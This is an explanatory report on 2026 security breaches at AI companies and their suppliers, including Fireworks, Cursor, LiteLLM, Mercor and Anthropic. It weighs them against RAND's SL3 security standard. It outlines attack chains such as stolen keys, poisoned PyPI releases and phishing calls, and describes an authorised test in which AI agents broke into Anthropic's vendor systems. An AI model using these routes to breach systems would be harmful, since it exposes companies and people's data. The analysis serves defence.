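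Fireworks linked the early October breach to a financially motivated group that sells access to language models. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this attribution is Fireworks' own claim. The motive is plausible because the group took secrets, but customers have mostly described exposed data rather than large bills for stolen computing. Claims Journal reported that the company gave no information about who carried out the second breach.

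Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort conversations for its Insights feature. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had reached a small set of Notion's data, which turned out to be only artificial test data. Notion still disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted all its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached real customer data too.

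Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces. For the vast majority of these workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. This only partly protects customers, because people often mention names or paste passwords into chats. Notion told affected customers to treat the transcripts as exposed and replace any credentials in them. It acted quickly once warned, but by the time it deleted its data, 11 days had passed since the intruders reached the development machines.

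Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, suffered a longer chain of thefts. It had given Fireworks a key to a read-only store of records from its coding agents, mostly from 2025. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that an attacker obtained this key and found credentials that Cursor had failed to remove from a few of the records. The attacker used those credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential there. On 29 October, the attacker used it to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the storage behind Cursor's extension marketplace.

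The malicious copies were available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one. The original key only let the attacker read files, but those files contained secrets that allowed the attacker to make changes. To judge the risk of a "read-only" key, a company therefore also has to know what is in the files it gives access to.

*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks, an Uber vendor, to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for it. Uber's alerts never went off. The theft exposed the records of more than 149,000 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026).

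### Making a stolen secret less useful

Companies can't prevent every theft of a secret, so much of the defence is limiting what a thief can do with one. The simplest measure is to make secrets expire. A thief who spends $100,000 a day spends about $4,200 an hour, so a secret that lasts an hour limits the loss to roughly that amount. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-term keys with short-term ones for this reason. But a thief who controls the account or machine that issues the secrets can keep requesting new ones, and an hour is long enough to copy a database.

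A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. With a cap of $10,000 a day, ten days of undetected use cost at most $100,000, compared with $1 million at the rate Mandiant saw. But once a thief uses up the day's allowance, the company's own products stop working, so firms with unpredictable demand may set the cap too high to help much. A cap also doesn't protect files such as Notion's transcripts, which intruders could have read without using any paid tokens.

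Usage alerts are less disruptive because they warn someone instead of cutting off the service, but they depend on the theft looking unusual. If a company normally spends $50,000 a day on AI, a thief who takes another $2,000 adds only 4%, which could easily pass for normal variation. A reseller with many stolen accounts can take a little from each. Monitoring for failed or unfamiliar logins may also miss someone using a valid secret, as Uber's experience shows.

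Thieves can also turn these protections off. Unit 42 found that attackers with a privileged developer's account can remove billing limits, disable alerts and logging, and create new keys. The login that uses a model should therefore not be able to change its own limits, and raising them should require a second person's approval. SL3 applies a similar multiparty rule to model weights, which criminals steal far less often than access.

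Another precaution is to accept a key only from approved networks, so that a reseller can't use it from a transfer station. Cursor extended such restrictions across its service providers after the attack. These restrictions don't stop an intruder who works from inside an approved network, such as from a supplier's compromised development machine.

Separating development systems from production, the systems that serve customers, limits how far such an intruder can go. This seems to have helped at both companies. Fireworks found no impact on its main service for running models, and Cursor's attacker never reached the separate system from which the company releases its software. But it did not protect customer data held in development systems. Engineers like to test with real data, so a company has to remove secrets and personal details before copying it into development, or use artificial data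 instead.

Revoking stolen secrets quickly is essential but difficult, because the company first has to find out which ones the thief has seen, including any in logs, chats and support messages. Cursor replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, even where it had no evidence of exposure. It also shut down more services than the evidence required, which temporarily disrupted some of its features. Revoking secrets can't recover copied data or stop intruders from getting in another way. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, but intruders came in through the cloud provider on 24 October.

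Fireworks accepted similar disruption. It suspended self-service dataset uploads and downloads, stopped processing prompts in large batches and moved some training jobs to isolated machines. These changes reduce what an attacker can reach with a stolen login, but they take away services that customers were paying for.

### RAND's limit on inferences

RAND's 2024 report also recommends limiting the number of inferences (runs of a model, such as answering a prompt) per credential. RAND intended the limit to protect the weights, since someone who collects enough of a model's answers can learn about its inner workings or train a rival model to imitate it. The limit would also slow a thief who resells access, but it isn't a good substitute for a spending cap.

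Suppose a provider allows 10,000 inferences a day for each key. A thief could spend at most $100 a day on short questions costing one cent each, but $50,000 on long tasks costing $5 each. These prices are invented, but they show why a customer worried about its bill should limit spending, while a developer worried about others copying its model has reason to count answers.

The limit is also weak at its intended purpose, because it applies to each credential separately. Techzine reports that some campaigns to extract the abilities of Google's models have used more than 100 million prompts. At 10,000 prompts a day, one key would take about 27 years to send that many, but a thousand stolen keys would take ten days. The market in stolen accounts makes it easier to collect that many keys, and each may belong to an honest customer with a normal history.

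A provider can look for signs that many accounts are serving one operation. Transfer stations send their customers' prompts through shared servers, and Unit 42 connected huge numbers of malicious requests to websites running one of the common resale programs. The provider is best placed to spot this pattern because each victim sees only its own account.

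## Whether a company can be secure when its suppliers are not

An AI company can run its own systems well and still lose data through a supplier or free software it uses. Fireworks' second breach began at its cloud provider, and the attack on Cursor began at Fireworks. At SL3, RAND requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to match the AI company's own security, and it bars third-party services from accessing the weights.

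Supporters of SL3 see a supplier breach as a failure to apply these rules, either because the company trusted a supplier it hadn't checked properly or because the supplier neglected a precaution. Critics answer that no company can enforce the first rule across thousands of software packages, contractors and business tools, many of which have suppliers of their own.

Suppose a company relies on 2,000 packages and vendors, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of compromising each one in a year. The chance that they compromise at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If stricter vetting makes every supplier ten times safer, that chance falls to 18%. If the company instead arranges its systems so that only 20 of the suppliers can reach the model weights, the chance that attackers compromise one of those 20 is about 2%. These numbers are invented and treat suppliers as independent, but they suggest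 that limiting which suppliers can reach the weights protects them better than trying to make every supplier safer. A company can't do the same with its payroll or customer list, which some outside product usually has to process.

The ban on third parties has some history behind it. In 2024, RAND counted one permanent leak of a leading AI model and a second, more debatable one. Meta and Mistral, which owned the models, had both given copies to outsiders before the leaks.

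But the ban can't keep out all third-party code, because the machines that train and run models need some of it. A library (a package of ready-made code) can generally do whatever the program that loads it can do, so even a company that follows SL3 closely has to trust some outsiders' code on the machines that hold its weights.

### Two poisoned versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free, open-source library that connects applications to AI models from many providers. Developers download it 97 million times a month, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Machines that run LiteLLM tend to hold keys for several AI services, which makes the library a valuable target for thieves. But the security company Trend Micro concluded that the attackers reached LiteLLM as their campaign spread through developers' tools, and that they hadn't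 specifically targeted AI infrastructure.

TeamPCP, the group that Unit 42 found working with LAPSUS$, started with Trivy, a free program that scans other software for security flaws. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) explain in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* that the group abused an automated process in Trivy's code repository. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March 2026 the group rewrote Trivy's tags, the labels developers use to request a particular version, so that they pointed to a malicious release.

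LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically whenever they built their software. According to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, their build system fetched Trivy by tag, so it downloaded the malicious version without anyone at LiteLLM changing anything. That version stole secrets from the build system, including a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public collection of packages for the Python programming language.

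Five days later the attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to upload two poisoned versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the code ran every time Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

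According to Snyk, the attack was discovered because a bug in the malicious code made it keep launching copies of itself until one user's machine ran out of memory. That user traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The attackers also tried to suppress the news by flooding the public discussion of the problem with spam and using stolen maintainer accounts to close it, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*.

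LiteLLM says the poisoned versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, while Integrity360 says PyPI blocked them almost three hours after the first upload. The two timelines can't both be right, because Integrity360 also puts the discovery at 69 minutes after that upload, when a 40-minute window would already have closed. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, repeat the 40-minute figure and say that PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM warns that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected, and it is safer to assume this longer window.

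Sources also disagree about the date of the attack, which happened on 24 March. LiteLLM and Integrity360 give that date, and Korolevski and Polkovnychenko published their analysis of the malware the same day. The Next Web and a lawsuit it describes give 27 March. The later date probably comes from another attack in the campaign, on a package from the communications company Telnyx. That attack became public on 27 March, according to Hartman (2026) in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*.

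### What Mercor confirmed and what LAPSUS$ claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. On 31 March it became the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach of its systems. It described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected and said outside investigators were at work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company did not answer specific questions about the gang's claims.

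LAPSUS$ said it had taken about 4 TB of Mercor's data. Hartman lists the claimed contents as 939 GB of source code, a 211 GB user database, and 3 TB of video interviews and identity documents such as passports. These figures add up to roughly the claimed total, but all of them come from the gang. The gang also published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that LAPSUS$ had some of Mercor's data, but not how much. The Next Web reports the 4 TB total as Mercor's own finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers, so the total is best treated as a claim.

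The route from LiteLLM to Mercor's files is also uncertain. Hartman relays a report that the thieves entered with a stolen login for Mercor's private network. That would be consistent with the use of malware that collects secrets, but Nolan wrote that it wasn't clear how LAPSUS$ had obtained the data.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web, which cites reporting by Wired. Meta made no public statement. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. A lawsuit filed on 1 April accuses Mercor of exposing more than 40,000 people to identity theft.

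Mercor's customers had a different worry, that a theft could reveal how they train their models. To produce useful data, a supplier must know which examples a developer wants and how workers should label them, and these instructions reveal a good deal about the developer's training methods. Mercor worked for several rivals at once, so one theft could expose the methods of all of them. Nolan described reports that this had happened as unconfirmed.

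LAPSUS$ listed no model weights among the items, so Mercor's customers could have met SL3 for their weights and still suffered this loss. RAND excluded training data from its 2024 report partly because developers often collect it from public sources or buy it, so they don't have exclusive control over it. This lack of exclusive control is a sensible reason to concentrate on weights, but it is also why a gang might prefer to steal the data from a supplier.

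The critics are right that SL3's rule becomes very hard to enforce beyond the first supplier. Supporters of SL3 can point to a specific mistake, since LiteLLM could have blocked the first step by requesting an exact copy of Trivy. But Meta's agreement was with Mercor, which used LiteLLM, which in turn used Trivy. To prevent the theft by enforcing the rule, Meta would have had to make Mercor inspect how LiteLLM's build system requested Trivy, a free scanner. Few customers look that far down the chain, and the people who maintain free software usually have no contract that obliges them to answer.

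### The second attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM then made most of the improvements a demanding customer would ask for. It hired Mandiant to investigate, replaced the maintainers' credentials and moved to a new build system with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026, the new build system "built, signed and published" another malicious version, 1.107.0.

The cause was a master key that the company had accidentally published in a file in May. The key gave access to an internal tool that runs AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key, Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool. The attacker stole three tokens for GitHub, the site that hosts LiteLLM's code, according to Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM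 release*.

According to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, the stolen tokens let the attacker both submit and approve the malicious release. SL3 relies on multiparty authorisation to protect sensitive code, but such a rule can fail in this way because a token can't prove that a second person gave the approval.

PyPI offered the poisoned version for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to figures from the cloud security company Wiz that Martin cites. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems can download the same package repeatedly. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to, which is also how a reseller of AI access would start.

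Leaving an exposed key active is a basic error, so supporters of SL3 can again blame poor implementation. But a customer would have struggled to find the error. A customer auditing LiteLLM that summer would have seen a new build system, an outside investigation and signed releases. The audit would not have revealed the key unless the customer had spotted the file before LiteLLM removed it.

Another attack that year reached a model developer's own software. On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including Mistral's Python package. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded Mistral's package. LiteLLM escaped because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of loading the package. Here the AI company was the unsafe supplier, as Anthropic might have seemed to be to Cursor users who received fake copies of its Claude Code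 extension.

### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026, security researchers at Cathedral, a start-up founded by four former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic through its suppliers' software. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the test was part of an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws and report them.

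Cathedral says its agents found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. According to its draft report, they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of these systems. It said they had reached business contacts at customers and partners and some basic account records, but not users' conversations with Claude, source code or weights. It also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software directly (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). If so, the 12 hours leave out much of the work. The failed attempts also suggest that Anthropic's software was harder to break into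 than the products it had bought, as critics of SL3's supplier rule would expect.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good research practice. Anthropic says its monitoring noticed "some of Cathedral's activity" before the researchers reported it, which suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. In *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Tangermann (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that it cut off the researchers' access the same day and had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

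Both companies have a stake in how the breach is seen. Cathedral sells AI-driven security and benefits when the victim is famous, and Yildirim notes that one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in making the breach sound small. Neither company has named the vendors or the flaws, so outsiders can't check whether those vendors met any particular standard.

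The outcome is consistent with SL3's design, in which an intruder can take over ordinary business software without reaching the weights. But it is weak evidence that the separation would hold against a gang. If Cathedral kept its access to a minimum, its agents may never have tried to get from the business systems to the weights, and the public accounts describe no such attempt. A criminal group would have had a strong reason to try, and by RAND's definition an OC3 operation has several months to do it.

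Attackers can also use business systems to get closer to the weights. IT management software may be able to create accounts, reset passwords or install programs on employees' computers. Staff sometimes paste credentials into messages, and Cursor's attacker moved from one system to the next by finding credentials in stored records. A company that puts the weights on a separate network therefore also needs separate administrator accounts for that network, so that someone who takes over the IT software can't use it to issue a valid login.

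Whether Anthropic's suppliers broke SL3's rule depends on what counts as sensitive material. If the term covers only weights and anything that could be used to reach them, a leak of salaries does not break the rule. If it also covers internal discussion of unreleased models, suppliers of messaging and transcription software have to meet the same standard as the AI company, and most developers would have to replace much of their office software.

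### How the defences work and where they fail

The table compares how four common defences would have worked against the two attacks on LiteLLM. The assessments are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Defence | March: attackers uploaded directly to PyPI | October: LiteLLM's own system built the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning every package to an exact copy | Keeps the poisoned versions out | Keeps it out until the user chooses to upgrade |
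| Waiting a week before installing a new version | Keeps them out | Keeps it out |
| Keeping an inventory of software | Helps to find affected machines afterwards | Helps to find affected machines afterwards |
| Checking that the official build system made the release | Exposes the uploads | Fails, because the official system did make it |

**Pinning** means telling a build system to install one exact version of a package instead of the newest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its software, pinned its dependencies and was unaffected in March. Many other projects received LiteLLM indirectly, because a tool they used depended on it without specifying a version. A company therefore has to pin the packages that its packages use. It also has to pin the contents and not just the label, since TeamPCP kept Trivy's labels and changed what they pointed to. It can do this with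 a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

However, pinned software misses later security fixes. In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin to a safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier". In April it disclosed a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 that could, under certain conditions, let outsiders into the program's database without logging in. Anyone who had followed the March advice and stayed on 1.82.6 was vulnerable to this different attack.

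Waiting before installing a new release gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious. This would have worked against both LiteLLM attacks because PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. But somebody has to install the new version and notice the problem, and in March the discovery depended on a bug in the malware. If everyone waited a week, some attacks would be discovered only in the second week.

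Waiting is also dangerous when the new version repairs a known flaw. Sysdig saw attackers try to exploit the April flaw about 36 hours after news of it spread, according to the security company Penligent. A company that waited seven days to update would have been exposed for another five and a half days. SL3 sets deadlines for installing updates for this reason. The usual compromise is to delay ordinary updates and install security fixes at once, but an attacker who controls a project can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

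LiteLLM has since opened a private registry where customers get fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does. Attackers can learn how a flaw works from a published fix, so early access gives customers time to update safely. The drawbacks are that everyone else has to wait for the fix and that the registry is one more channel an attacker could try to take over.

**Software inventories** list every package and version a company uses, including those brought in by other packages. After the March attack, LiteLLM shared user-written scripts that searched old build records for the two poisoned versions. A company with a good inventory would have had less to search. Speed matters because TeamPCP automatically checked which stolen secrets still worked and started exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours, as Hartman reported from Wiz's investigation.

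An inventory can still miss a package that a build system installed for a few minutes and then deleted, and malware can steal a key in that time. An inventory also covers only the company's own machines, so Meta could have had a perfect one and still not known that Mercor used LiteLLM.

**Signed builds** let users check where a release came from. The developer's build system attaches a digital signature or a record of how it made the file. After March, LiteLLM promised such records so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us". They would have exposed the March uploads, which didn't come from the official system. The October release had a genuine signature, so users who checked it would have been misled. In November LiteLLM stopped relying on a stored signing key, which could be stolen, but the October attacker hadn't needed to steal one. Only a careful review of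 the new code, by someone whose approval the attacker couldn't fake, would have caught that release before it went out.

A company can also limit what malicious code can do once it is running. The March malware had to send stolen secrets to an unfamiliar web address. The theft would have failed on a server allowed to connect only to a short list of approved addresses, even though the supplier's software was compromised. This restriction suits the machines that hold model weights, which need few outside connections, but is much less practical on a programmer's laptop. A thief can also sometimes get around it by sending data through an approved service.

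**Data minimisation** limits what thieves can steal from a vendor. If LAPSUS$ described the data it took from Mercor accurately, about three-quarters of it consisted of interviews and identity documents. Mercor could have deleted passport scans after checking them, or used a specialist that checked them and returned only a yes or no. An AI company can also divide a project among several vendors so that none sees the whole plan, although it then has more vendors to monitor.

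The method works least well for the secrets that worried Mercor's customers, because a vendor can't label data without knowing the labelling rules. A customer also can't easily verify that a vendor has deleted its copies. Some of the material, such as the vendor's source code and its contractors' records, never belongs to the customer.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Mercor's investigators could settle part of the dispute by publishing which secret the thieves used first, where they got it and which precaution would have stopped them. The breach looks like poor implementation if they used a password that Mercor should have replaced after the 24 March warning, but it supports the critics if the thieves were inside before anyone issued a warning.

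AI developers could also disclose whether any of their machines installed LiteLLM 1.82.7, 1.82.8 or 1.107.0, and whether those machines had access to weights. Searching old build records for three version numbers is quick, and the answer would reveal little to criminals once the company had replaced its secrets. If companies with strict controls installed the poisoned versions as often as other companies, but never on machines with access to weights, their protection came from keeping the weights separate and not much from vetting suppliers.

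Two staged tests would examine this more directly. In one, testers would start with full control of a company's sales, HR and IT software and spend several weeks trying to reach the weights, which Cathedral apparently didn't do. In the other, the company would hide a harmless, marked package among its indirect dependencies, then count how many machines ran it, check whether any of them held weights, and time how long the security team took to find them all.

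It is harder to find out whether holding suppliers to SL3's standard makes them safer. Suppose 4% of ordinary suppliers suffer a serious breach each year, compared with 2% of those that pass a strict audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 suppliers of each kind for a year. No AI company has that many audited suppliers, but cyber-insurers cover thousands of businesses and see their security records and claims.

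## Whether technical controls hold when employees are tricked, bribed or coerced

Some criminals get into a company by tricking, bribing or threatening an employee. Supporters of SL3 assume this will sometimes work, but argue that the company can survive it because no employee acting alone can copy the model weights or change the software that protects them. Critics reply that ordinary employees can access most of what a gang wants, so criminals will still get in through employees however well the company guards its weights.

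In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, voice and email phishing together accounted for 17% of break-ins, and software flaws accounted for about twice as many. The true share involving deception is probably higher, because gangs also buy logins from other criminals, who may have got them by tricking employees over the phone.

### How the callers get in

Krebs on Security, citing Mandiant, describes how the alleged alliance of LAPSUS$, Scattered Spider and ShinyHunters tricked employees in January 2026. A caller claiming to be from the IT department told an employee that the company was updating its multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. The caller sent the employee to a website with the company's branding, where the criminals captured the password and one-time code the employee typed in. They then registered their own device as the employee's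 second proof of identity, so they could log in again without another call.

The password was for single sign-on, a system in which one login opens many of a company's applications. RAND recommends single sign-on even at SL1 because it leaves a company with fewer login systems to defend, but an attacker who succeeds with one phone call can open all of those applications.

Criminals also call the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost a phone and can't log in, and ask for a password reset or to register a new device. Real employees often make the same requests, and refusing one may keep a colleague from working. A criminal who already has the password can instead send repeated login requests to the employee's phone until the employee approves one by mistake or to stop the interruptions.

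The crews also recruit insiders. If an employee sells them a login, they don't need to deceive anyone, and the employee can tell them which systems are worth searching.

These methods have worked against large technology companies for years. In 2022, LAPSUS$ broke into Nvidia, and Microsoft confirmed that the group had also stolen some of Microsoft's source code through access the company called "limited". RAND also lists a breach that year at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. LAPSUS$ reached Okta through an outside vendor and gained access to 366 companies. The login a gang needs may therefore belong to someone at a firm the victim has never dealt with.

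Scattered Spider's alleged victims include the software companies Twilio and Mailchimp and the casino operator MGM Resorts. The attack on MGM disrupted parts of Las Vegas for days and cost the company an estimated $100 million, according to *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026). One member, Tyler Buchanan, admitted using information stolen from companies to find cryptocurrency owners and steal from them. A gang can therefore profit from a company's customer list even if the company refuses to pay a ransom.

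### Which control stops which trick

A hardware security key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to log in. It answers a mathematical challenge from the website, and the answer is valid only for that site's real address. If a caller sends the employee to a fake site, the key produces nothing the criminals can use on the real one. The employee also has no code to read out over the phone and no request to approve by mistake. RAND accepts text messages and phone apps at SL1 but requires hardware keys at SL2 for sensitive actions, such as using the weights or changing the code that protects them. A company that requires keys only for those actions leaves its sales and HR staff open to the January trick.

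Employees lose security keys, so every company needs a way to replace them, and criminals will call the help desk to try to exploit it. The help desk can phone the employee back on a number already in the company's records, ask the employee's manager to confirm the request, or require the employee to come in person. One reader of the Krebs on Security article described a criminal who took over an HR executive's account and messaged a colleague about a password reset. The attempt failed when the colleague asked for a phone call. If the attackers specialise in phone calls, the colleague should place the call instead of waiting to receive one.

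A help desk agent under pressure may skip such a check. At SL3, RAND wants companies to enforce their rules through software wherever they can, rather than rely on people to remember them. Its example is the millions of emails meant for the American military's ".mil" addresses that were sent to Mali's ".ml" addresses instead. For a help desk, enforcement through software would mean a reset tool that stays locked until a second person confirms the caller's identity, so a persuasive caller would have to deceive two people.

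Managed devices are computers that the company has approved and controls. If its systems accept only these devices, a criminal with a valid password and code still can't log in from their own computer. This also blocks the last step of the January attacks, as long as nobody can register a new device over the phone.

| Trick | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fake login page | Hardware keys | The caller asks for a weaker way to log in |
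| Repeated login requests | Hardware keys | Older applications may still accept phone approvals |
| Call to the help desk | Identity check enforced by software | The criminal deceives or bribes the person who confirms |
| Login bought from an employee | Managed devices | The employee does the stealing on an approved computer |
| Stolen session token | Frequent new logins, managed devices | Malware works from the employee's own computer |
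| Bribe or threat | Multiparty authorisation | Two people collude, or the data needs no approval |

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a secret called a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Password-stealing malware can copy this token, and a thief who loads it into another browser skips the login, however secure it is. RAND limits this danger for sensitive actions by requiring staff to use the hardware key again each time, or whenever more than about 60 seconds have passed since they last used it, so a stolen token works for those actions for about a minute at most. Anthropic requires privileged cloud staff to log in again every hour, which gives a thief more time, although its systems also reject unapproved devices.

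Malware on the employee's own laptop is harder to stop. It can wait until the employee uses the key, then act from an approved device on an approved network. Because it passes every login check, the company has to rely on limits on what that employee may do. These limits are strict for the weights, including output caps and a second person's approval. They are much looser for email and shared documents, because requiring a second approval each time a manager opens a file would be impractical. The evidence so far therefore supports SL3's critics on almost everything except the weights, where it supports SL3's defenders.

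### Bribes, threats and collusion

RAND warns that bribing an employee is easier and less risky than most people imagine, because the briber can lie. A criminal can pose as a company that pays people to try its new product, and give them malware. The criminal can also tailor the lie to the employee's beliefs. For example, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help a stranger who claims to be working to slow it down. If the employee refuses and reports the approach, they can only describe the criminal's false identity.

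Criminals can also threaten employees, and even a minor criminal can find out where someone lives. They can create leverage by persuading an employee to break a small rule, such as copying one harmless file, and then threatening to reveal the violation unless the employee does more.

RAND's bribery cases come from espionage rather than organised crime. They include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years and said he did it only for the money, and two US Navy sailors arrested in 2023 for allegedly selling sensitive military information to China. These cases show that people in closely guarded organisations will sell secrets, but are weak evidence of how often gangs manage to buy them. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but disagreed widely about how feasible it was to recruit or coerce staff.

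Gangs can afford bribes. The FBI has linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments (Ticong, 2026, *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*). That averages about $500,000 per breach, though some victims presumably paid nothing and others much more. A gang with that income could pay a help-desk worker a year's salary and still make a large profit.

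Requiring two people to authorise an action makes a single bribe much less useful. Suppose 20 people are allowed to copy the weights, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one of them is corrupt is about 18%, but the chance that at least two are is only 1.7%. In a group of 100, these figures rise to 63% and 26%. The two-person rule therefore works best in a small group, which supports the experts who wanted RAND to cut the number of authorised people further. The rule also covers changes to sensitive code, and the team that writes such code may be large.

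The calculation treats employees as independent, but a corrupt employee might recruit a friend. RAND also requires a senior executive's approval for full copies of the weights, which makes collusion harder. At SL4, unlike SL3, guards must prevent even a pair of employees from reaching the machines that hold the weights without further approval.

The two-person rule also protects honest employees, because there is less reason to threaten someone who can't act alone. It protects the senior executive less, because their name is usually public and every copy needs their approval. The alliance already harasses executives to collect ransoms, so a company should plan for the same pressure on the people who approve copies. The company can let a threatened approver pass the decision to a colleague without giving a reason.

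### RAND's insider programme

At SL3, RAND calls for background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It also calls for companies to train staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and for leadership to make sure that someone investigates each report.

Repeated screening is meant to catch changes that happen after hiring, such as new debts or a new grievance, but it can miss a great deal. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for well over a decade while working in the American intelligence services, which screen their staff heavily. She acted out of political conviction, so a search for money problems would not have exposed her. An employee whom a gang began threatening last week may also have a clean record.

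Reporting worrying behaviour may be more useful. RAND cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. Some of those people may have seen it as worrying only afterwards, and in most cases nobody noticed anything.

Each employee a gang tries to bribe might report the offer. Suppose 10% of employees would accept a bribe, and 40% of those who refuse would report it. The gang's chance of finding one willing employee before anyone reports it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or about 22%. Its chance of finding two, as it would need to under a two-person rule, is about 5%. If good training doubled the reporting rate to 80%, those chances would fall to about 12% and 1.5%. The percentages are made up, but they suggest that reporting and the two-person rule strengthen each other.

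RAND also wants employees to know that the company monitors their use of the weights. The company may warn them that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, "whether intentionally or due to negligence", and ask them to sign a statement about it. Signing seems to make people more aware of the rules and more likely to follow them.

This kind of deterrence could backfire with employees who have been tricked. Someone who has just given a code to a criminal posing as an IT worker should call the security team at once, since the criminals may need only minutes to register their own device. An employee who fears prosecution for negligence may wait or say nothing. RAND says that at SL2, reporting a lost device should be "very easy and blameless", and the same makes sense for deceived employees. A company can reserve its threats for people who steal deliberately or hide a mistake.

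Parts of the programme also work against outsiders. Monitoring that catches a dishonest researcher can also catch a criminal using a researcher's login, and a colleague who reports an odd message from the account may expose either one. Background checks don't stop a criminal who is using the account of someone who has already passed them. They are useful mainly against people whom an attacker has trained and sent to apply for jobs, a slow and costly method that RAND associates with capable states.

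### The arrest at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of bugging an executive conference room. OpenAI had found a recording device plugged into the back of a television there on about 30 September, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The device was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to attend meetings there.

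The engineer, a Saudi citizen, pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge of intercepting spoken communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). Prosecutors have since also accused him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

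Prosecutors' allegations about his supporters involve a state, not a criminal gang. They say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to leave the country after the arrest. His lawyers say the officer is a relative by marriage, and that the family had booked a trip for his paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging. By mid-October, prosecutors had not said what they thought he wanted to do with the recordings, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026). A court later released him on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked it to reverse that decision and were due to argue for this at a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

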